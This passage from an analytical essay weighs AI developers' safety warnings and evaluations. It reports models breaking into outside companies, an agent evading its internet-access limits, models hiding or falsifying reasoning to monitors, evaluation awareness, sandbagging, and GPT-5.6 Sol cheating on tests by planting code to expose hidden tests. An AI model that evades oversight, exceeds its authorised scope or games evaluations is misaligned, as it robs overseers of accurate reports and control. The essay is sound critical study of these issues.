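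Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing also supports acting now. The company said the models had been running without the monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters) that it uses on public versions. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from Anthropic. Chan concluded from this summer's incidents that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

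A third case did less harm but took longer to come out. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, at least ten weeks after it happened. In May the company had celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the misbehaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared escapes from internal testing to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

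These cases establish that unreleased models can affect outsiders, but they are not evidence that the damage is usually large. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could do far worse. In September, the sponsors of three state laws likewise called the summer's events "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). This argument is reasonable if containment and training stay as they were. But the events also alarmed the companies, which are now spending more on both. The next swarm may therefore be more capable and better contained, and nobody can yet say whether capability or containment will improve faster.

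There is less evidence for theft and misuse by staff. Still, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems in the autumn. Many of these may have been trivial, but the number suggests that a company that stresses safety had let its security fall behind its models.

The argument is most convincing for models that stay unreleased for a long time. If a developer releases a model three weeks after finishing it, a government loses little by waiting for independent tests. But Anthropic may never release Model 2, and a government that waited for public access would then wait forever. Elon Musk, responding to Amodei, doubted that research would slow but said that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes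 Three-Step Plan*. That would make long-unreleased models more common. It would reduce misuse by customers but leave all three of METR's dangers in place.

### The staff who spoke to Axios

The most alarming recent claims come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

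According to the sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control. This is only weak confirmation, since companies often avoid arguing with anonymous critics. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article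 includes no response from executives to the charge that they would choose profits over safety.

Mills published no transcripts or measurements, so the central claim is very hard to interpret. "Impossible to control" could mean that a model evades its monitors once in a thousand runs when testers try hard to provoke it, or that it does so every day in ordinary work. Two dozen people may be describing many separate events, or a handful that everybody at the company has heard about. Employees who work on safety will also see more failures than those who don't.

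Outsiders can check part of the claim about ability. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. A correct proof would be excellent evidence that the developer has a very capable model, but no evidence about whether the developer can control it.

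The testimony is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, and of worry that extends beyond one or two unhappy employees. Some of it matches what staff have said under their own names. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The testimony can't establish how often models deceive their monitors, or that the problem has no solution. Investigators can probably best use it to decide what to ask for. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Their evidence would be much stronger if they testified by name and brought the test records.

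### Urgency and the cost of being wrong

The strongest objection to this view is that having only six months to act gives a government reason to investigate quickly, but doesn't make the danger more likely to be real. A company could even use a deadline to discourage people from checking its claims. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone.

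Defenders of early action can reply that ignoring a correct warning is worse than acting on an exaggerated one. If a government makes companies test models before using them internally and the warnings are exaggerated, the companies lose some time and money. If it does nothing and the warnings are right, the damage may be permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen model. A government can therefore reasonably act on a danger it thinks is unlikely.

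This is a good reply, but anyone who describes a terrible enough disaster could use it to demand almost anything. Delay also does harm, and Amodei's own beliefs imply that the harm is large. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay would mean a great many more deaths. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is one reason he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

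Whether the unequal stakes justify a measure therefore depends on how much of a burden it would be if the warning were false. METR recommended that companies test models before widespread internal use, secure their weights and protect whistleblowers. These steps are a fairly small burden, and people who think developers exaggerate have as much reason to want them as people who fully believe the warnings. The July statement's request for tools to slow down later is similar, since a government can build the tools and never use them.

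Amodei asks for more in his second essay, published on 30 November. Diario TI reports that he wants regulators to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. He also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait, according to Punto Informatico, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Such delays would slow development for no benefit if the danger is imaginary, so they require more confidence in the findings than METR's proposals do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Break-ins at five companies, with little reported damage, and a set of anonymous interviews are too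 little evidence to support a permanent ban on their own.

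## The case for discounting findings that outsiders cannot test

Sceptics would give developers' warnings much less weight, even when they are used to support measures far milder than a ban. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of exaggeration since at least May 2025. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, have also attacked the warnings. Sacks and Huang oppose new AI regulation, but Marcus wants the government to oversee what companies release.

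Few of these critics call the danger imaginary. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that collects Sacks's remarks, quotes him calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". He complained that Anthropic had exaggerated them beyond the evidence.

Sceptics often present four arguments as if they were one: alarming findings advertise the developer's product, they lead to rules that hurt its rivals, nobody can refute a claim that nobody can test, and a model's success in a test is not the same as harm in the real world. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

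### Alarm as advertising

The first argument is that claiming a model is dangerous can help market it. During the excitement over Mythos, the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily (2026) wrote, "Nothing markets a product like the claim that it is too powerful to sell." Customers ignore most boasts, but this one is more believable because the company seems to be giving up sales. Two months later, Anthropic put the model on sale with added guardrails. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped in the meantime.

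Developers' interest in attracting customers is a good reason to be wary of their findings about raw ability, since security companies will want to buy a model that finds security holes nobody else can find. It explains findings about failed safeguards or disobedient models much less well. No customer wants a model that ignores its instructions, and Anthropic did not attract buyers by admitting the lapse in its bioweapon filters.

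Alarming claims about a model can also lose its developer business. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), whose headline calls Anthropic's warnings "pure hype", reports that the US government put export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after it added safeguards. If the warnings helped bring about those controls, any publicity Anthropic gained from them was expensive.

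### Alarm as a way to shape the law

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He worried that models would be delayed while China caught up, and that only the largest companies could afford the process. In a reply in Fortune, Jeremy Kahn pointed out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

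According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, after Amodei's essay of 30 November Sacks more specifically accused Anthropic's lobbyists of wanting a federal law to cover every model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. A start-up that fine-tunes a freely downloadable model just over that threshold "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", Sacks wrote. Anthropic has generally answered such accusations by pointing to the exemptions for small developers in bills it has supported.

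If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, he has a point. A law aimed at the most dangerous models doesn't need to cover models a hundred times smaller, and the paperwork would burden a start-up far more than Anthropic. But lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold or exempting companies with little revenue. A company can report a real danger and then lobby for a self-serving law about it, so a flaw in the bill is weak evidence against the finding.

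Other critics object to nearly the opposite feature. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that rules aimed only at frontier companies would let the incumbents write them and keep others out. So Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture whether or not the law covers small companies. Both criticisms could be right about some version of the bill, but a motive that fits every possible proposal can't explain why the company chose this one.

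Huang suggested a different motive, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. He said companies asking for AI-specific rules may want to escape responsibilities they already have under existing law. In a passage from his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Anyone can read a bill to check whether it follows that principle, so Huang's suspicion is easier to settle than most in this dispute.

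### Claims that nobody can refute

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who summed up the problem when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026: "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". According to Marcus, the friend did not doubt that Mythos had found vulnerabilities, but could not tell under what conditions it had found them or how much people had helped.

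The Russian article Ящик Пандоры's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, warned against accepting the claims while they lacked a false-positive rate (how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there) and a clear account of how people had checked the results by hand. When a model reports thousands of flaws, a count of successes does not show whether most are mistakes, which would leave its users with an enormous amount of sorting, or nearly all are real, which would be an emergency for defenders.

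Anthropic had a fair reason for withholding some of the evidence, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before it was repaired. But a false-positive rate would not help them, and sceptics can reasonably ask for details like this that would help readers and not attackers.

Skeptics have a weaker case when they treat an untestable claim as a false one. Jensen Huang told CBS that there was a 0% chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030, and called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Nobody has measured either number, and Huang's is more extreme because no evidence could change a probability of zero.

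Some reports have also made Huang's dismissal look like an answer to evidence he hadn't seen. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* places his view that such fears are a "distraction" beside the staff interviews of November 2026. But he had called fears of existential threats a distraction by 24 September. Ruberry (2026) reported this in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, two months before those interviews appeared. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, his newest statement is about Nvidia's own concerns, including a future for open-weight AI (models that anyone can download).

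According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, Huang's advice to a company that lacks confidence in its product is "don't release it", and he thinks market forces will ensure this without new laws. But holding back a product doesn't prevent all harm, since one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

### Success in a test and harm in the world

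Even an honest, repeatable test result may be little help in predicting what will happen outside the test. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a technology changes the world as people and organisations adopt it, which tends to take decades, and not when its abilities improve in the laboratory. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so they don't mean that AI is trivial. A model can do very well in a bar exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job. They would also put many defences outside the model, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

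Marcus raised similar doubts about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary of his May 2026 post "Misplaced panic over AI progress", his main objections are that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks are mostly in software, and that some of the improvement may come from tools attached to the model.

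These are good objections to claims that AI will soon replace most workers, because an employee who fails half the time is not much use. They matter less for attacks, because an intruder who can try again needs only one success and doesn't care whether the model or an attached tool provided it.

The gap between a test and real harm varies by field. In biology it is large, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with AI finished the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without it. In cybersecurity a practice network is much like a real one, and the July break-in began as a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is also weaker for internal deployment, because a developer can put a new model to work on its own code as soon as it is ready. Their argument is a strong reason to doubt that a high score on a biology benchmark means an epidemic is near, but a fairly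 weak one to doubt that an agent which breaks into test systems could break into real ones.

### How much to believe an interested source

A warning is weaker evidence if its source has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much weaker.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if it did. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and the developer warns about 180 of them. How far the reader should trust a warning depends on how many of the 800 harmless models the developer also warns about.

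| Chance of a warning about a harmless model | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

A reader who hears a warning should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 82% if the developer seldom gives false alarms, or to 43% if it gives them fairly often. If the developer warns as often about harmless models as about dangerous ones, the estimate should stay at 20%.

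The estimate never falls below 20% in these examples, a point often overlooked by people who dismiss a warning because of who gave it. Fat Tail Daily, like many others, compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. The villagers in that story were right to stop treating his cries as evidence of a wolf, but they went wrong by taking them as evidence that there was none. A warning could lower the estimate only if the developer were more likely to give it about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and no sceptic has shown that.

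The same arithmetic shows why outside testing matters so much. A developer has much the same motive to exaggerate whether or not its model is public. But if customers can try the model next week, an exaggeration will soon embarrass the company, so false warnings should be rarer. Keeping a model secret might move a developer from the first row of the table towards the second, even if the developer is no less honest than before.

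A second warning adds less evidence if it isn't independent of the first. At the 30% rate, two independent warnings would raise the estimate from 20% to 43% and then to 69%. Two essays by the same chief executive would raise it less, because if something led him to exaggerate in the first, it may have done so again in the second. Warnings from two companies that sell similar products are somewhat better evidence, but the companies still share a commercial interest.

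Readers should also assume that false warnings are rarer when a company admits its own negligence than when it describes how capable its model is.

Sceptics have interests too. Huang called the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, "deeply untrue" at an investor conference where he also defended his forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure spending by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*. Nvidia would collect much of that money, and a slowdown would threaten it. Suppose Huang would deny the danger 95% of the time if it were false and 90% of the time if it were true. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real should then lower that estimate to about 19% after hearing his denial. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology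 companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, so his word deserves a discount as well. But anyone who obtains the draft can check his claim about the 10^25 threshold without relying on his word.

### Pauses and shelved releases

Warnings are easy to issue, so what companies give up is a better test of whether they believe their own. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be worth taking for someone sincere but not for someone pretending.

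Suppose a pause costs a company *C* and brings publicity worth *B*. A company that wants only publicity will pause if *B* is greater than *C*. A company that believes the danger is real also expects the pause to spare it harm worth *S*, so it will pause if *B* + *S* is greater than *C*. Outsiders can use the pause to tell the two companies apart only when *C* lies between *B* and *B* + *S*. If the pause costs $5 billion, the publicity is worth $2 billion and the harm avoided is worth $4 billion, only the company that believes in the danger will pause. If the publicity is worth $6 billion instead, both will pause, and outsiders can't tell from the pause which company believes in the danger.

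A company can pause purely to protect itself, for example from lawsuits or theft of its model. A costly pause is therefore evidence that the company believes there is a problem, but not that it is virtuous. That belief could also be mistaken.

OpenAI's first pause is fairly weak evidence by this standard. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By then the industry knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company that cared only about its reputation might well have done the same. The pause may also have cost less than it appeared to, because chips not being used for training can often serve customers instead.

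OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended pause is harder to explain as publicity, since the company can't know in advance how much the pause will set back its work. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, and that a pause with no end date can be very short.

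The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Late that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product launch over a defect that makes the model less attractive to buyers. A company seeking only publicity would more likely have announced that the model was too capable to release. The sceptic's best answer is that this was ordinary business prudence, as Huang recommends. That may well be right, but a company that holds back a product because of a defect presumably believes the defect is real. Outsiders also can't rule out that OpenAI dropped the model because it was too expensive to run or not much better than its predecessor.

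Anthropic got little publicity from pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. It disclosed the pause in a long post that also discussed weaknesses in its own controls, which suggests the disclosure was not meant as advertising. But outsiders cannot estimate how much the pause set Anthropic back, because Anthropic decided which environments counted as risky and may have been able to continue most of its training in the others.

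Anthropic gave more detail about its November delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such transfers can set a company back in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also hard to fake, because hundreds of employees would know.

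Sceptics can point out that nobody outside the company had seen the November schedule. Large projects often slip, and a company whose new computers weren't ready could present a delay it couldn't avoid as a safety measure. OhmyNews also finds the timing suspicious, because Google's Gemini 4 models had just overtaken Claude by some assessments, and a company that is falling behind would like everyone to slow down. That motive explains Amodei's call for a legal speed limit better than it explains the delay, because if Anthropic was losing its lead, stopping alone would put it further behind.

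Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, who worries more about AI than Amodei does, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. That seems a fair reading of the pauses too.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

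Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Karpf (2026) had anticipated the contradiction in September, writing in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

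Anthropic's listing is poor evidence about whether it is interested only in money, because a company following Amodei's stated strategy would also have gone public. He argues that Anthropic can do more to move the industry towards safer practices if it leads, and leading takes enormous amounts of capital. But the listing does change the reward for a well-timed warning, because the company, its staff and its early investors can now gain or lose billions in a day.

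Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% to $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. The offer price had been $83. The rise added $190 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). If investors were rewarding caution, the publicity was worth far more than six weeks of training, so a company that was only pretending to be worried would have paused too.

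There are other explanations for the rise. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining a major MSCI index, and the German investor article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell which factor was decisive. Bargain hunters were probably buying too, since the shares had dipped below the offer price the week before. Technology shares rose generally, and Alphabet, which had announced no pause, gained 7.4%. The dip came on 24 November, the day Axios published the staff's fears about uncontrollable models. If one day's price is evidence that alarm attracts investors, the fall that day is evidence that it deters them. In any case, the company had to decide on the delay without knowing how investors would react.

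The delay may also have been aimed at the AI safety community. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from that community, once its closest ally. Amodei says many recruits join the company because of its reputation for responsibility, so it had a commercial reason to repair that reputation regardless of any effect on its share price.

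A stock market listing also makes lying riskier. American securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about something important, and a false account of why its next product is late could easily qualify. The law does much less to discourage exaggerated warnings. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus included "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. But lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into such documents, because companies get into trouble for leaving one out. Investors could more easily hold Anthropic to its statement that no security incident caused the delay. If that statement is untrue, people who bought shares on 30 November will have a motive to find out and the legal means to do so.

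## The case that published findings understate the danger

Sceptics worry that developers exaggerate what their models can do. Other critics worry more about reassuring findings, in which a developer reports that a model failed a test or stayed below a threshold. They think such findings often make a model look safer than it is, even if the developer is honest, because a test can easily miss an ability the model has.

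### Why a score is a lower bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general argument that a test score is only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a practice system has the ability to do so, whatever later tests show. If it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out, and they have no principled way to tell which.

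How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. If the danger is misuse, testers only have to find what attackers could find, and they have an advantage over attackers when they can test versions of the model that rarely refuse requests. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a determined state. The advantage disappears if attackers get the model's weights. If the danger is a model acting on its own, outdoing human attackers isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

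How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how good the test is, so Barnett and Thiergart are too sweeping when they conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence. Suppose that 100 of 200 models have a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability never passes. If the test detects the ability 95% of the time, 105 models fail and only 5 of them (5%) are dangerous. If it detects the ability 60% of the time, 40 of the 140 models that fail (29%) are dangerous. At a detection rate of only 5%, 95 of the 195 that fail (49%) are dangerous, which is barely below the 50% rate before testing.

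A developer that wants readers to trust a low score has to show that its testers would probably have found a dangerous capability if the model had it. Published reports tend to be weakest on this point.

### The same model with better tools

Something similar to a 5% detection rate has happened in practice. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. Other researchers then ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

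Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, collected other examples in 2025. One involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

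The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman argues that several attempts are more realistic, because people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. This is right for tasks where the user can easily recognise a good answer, but less convincing where a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

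Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these cases because they were bad, and that outsiders cannot do a systematic analysis while companies hide most of their methods. The examples show that weak elicitation can greatly understate a model's abilities, but not how often it does. A large underestimate also doesn't always mean the model was dangerous. He thinks the model in the Meta case wasn't, but that Meta reached its reassuring conclusion for a bad reason.

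### Scores without an explanation

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe, because the companies rarely explained why their scores, which were often high, indicated safety.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 4 are a good example. The company said it had ruled out dangerous abilities, and it named two groups of network-attack exercises as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first group, Opus 4 solved the one easy exercise and one of the three medium ones, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. The second group used three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, and Anthropic said only that Opus 4 had generally done better on all three.

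Opus 4 had therefore done fairly well on the exercises that Anthropic had singled out. Anthropic may still have been right, because a model could pass all of these exercises and be no use in attacking a well-defended company. But then Anthropic must have had some other reason for ruling out the danger, and Stein-Perlman could not find it in the report.

Developers have since changed some of this. They now sometimes admit they cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI has also begun publishing how often its agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company.

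Outside evaluators also contribute to some system cards. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic printed METR's summary in the model's system card that September. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This is an improvement, but METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so readers still lack an explanation of what a score implies. Longer access can lead outsiders to a more worrying conclusion than the developer's. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold that it said in August it had not reached.

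### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer can also understate a model's abilities by testing only the version that customers get, which may score low just because it refuses to answer. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask companies to report results both with and without safeguards.

Some decisions require both results. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses with them, a company may be able to offer it safely through its own servers, but should not let people download it. If a model has no dangerous abilities but rarely refuses, it may be safe to release, although its developer needs better safeguards before training a stronger one. Even a perfect record of refusals covers only the tricks that testers have tried, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

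In early 2025 few companies reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had tested only the safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5, while letting customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested a low-refusal version without saying how often that version refused, and reported no results for the safeguarded one. OpenAI did best, publishing detailed results for both versions of its o1 model.

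Outside evaluators mostly had only the safeguarded versions at that time. For METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version.

### Models that recognise a test

Better tools may help a tester learn more about what a model can do, but the model may still act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run at OpenAI. They also found that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they recognised a test, so a test that looks artificial can make a model seem better behaved than it is.

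More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate, so outsiders cannot say how much the problem has grown since the 2025 experiment.

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on the skill until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for known kinds of software flaw but not for kinds that humans haven't discovered, because there are no examples to train on. However, a model that recognises a test may instead look for the answer key, which could raise its score.

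Testers often detect awareness and cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If that reasoning leaves out or misdescribes what led to the answer, testers will undercount both. The staff who spoke to Axios in November 2026 said this sometimes happened with the most advanced models. Developers can reduce the risk by not penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, since a penalised model might learn to stop writing it while behaving just as badly. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such penalties.

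METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would catch something worse. That judgement looked too generous the next month, when Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing.

METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The worry is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the argument, because no test result can be reassuring if bad behaviour is evidence of danger and good behaviour is evidence of concealment. People who make this argument need to say what other evidence would reassure them. METR suggests deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

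### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure Sol's time horizon shows how a single model can appear both ordinary and extraordinary. METR gives a model software tasks that take people known lengths of time, then fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, and *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance of success is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*.

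METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
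|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and behind Mythos. Counting cheating as success probably overstates Sol's ability, since finding an answer key doesn't show that a model can write the program. It does show some skill at breaking into things, which is a separate worry.

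When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several long tasks. Long tasks matter most for evaluating a strong model, and METR has few of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The curve is sensitive to results on a few long tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and 65% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of 28 hours. If the model instead succeeds on 75% of the sixteen-hour tasks, the horizon rises to about 226 hours. With only five tasks of that length, one extra success would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, twice the 10-point difference between these two cases.

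METR therefore considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The results depended mainly on how it detected and scored cheating, and METR thought the wording of the instructions could also change how often a model cheats. Even without this problem, its estimates for strong models are very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

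METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well have been right, but the outside test was supposed to make readers less dependent on the developer, and its conclusion relied partly on the developer's own figures.

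### When tests overstate

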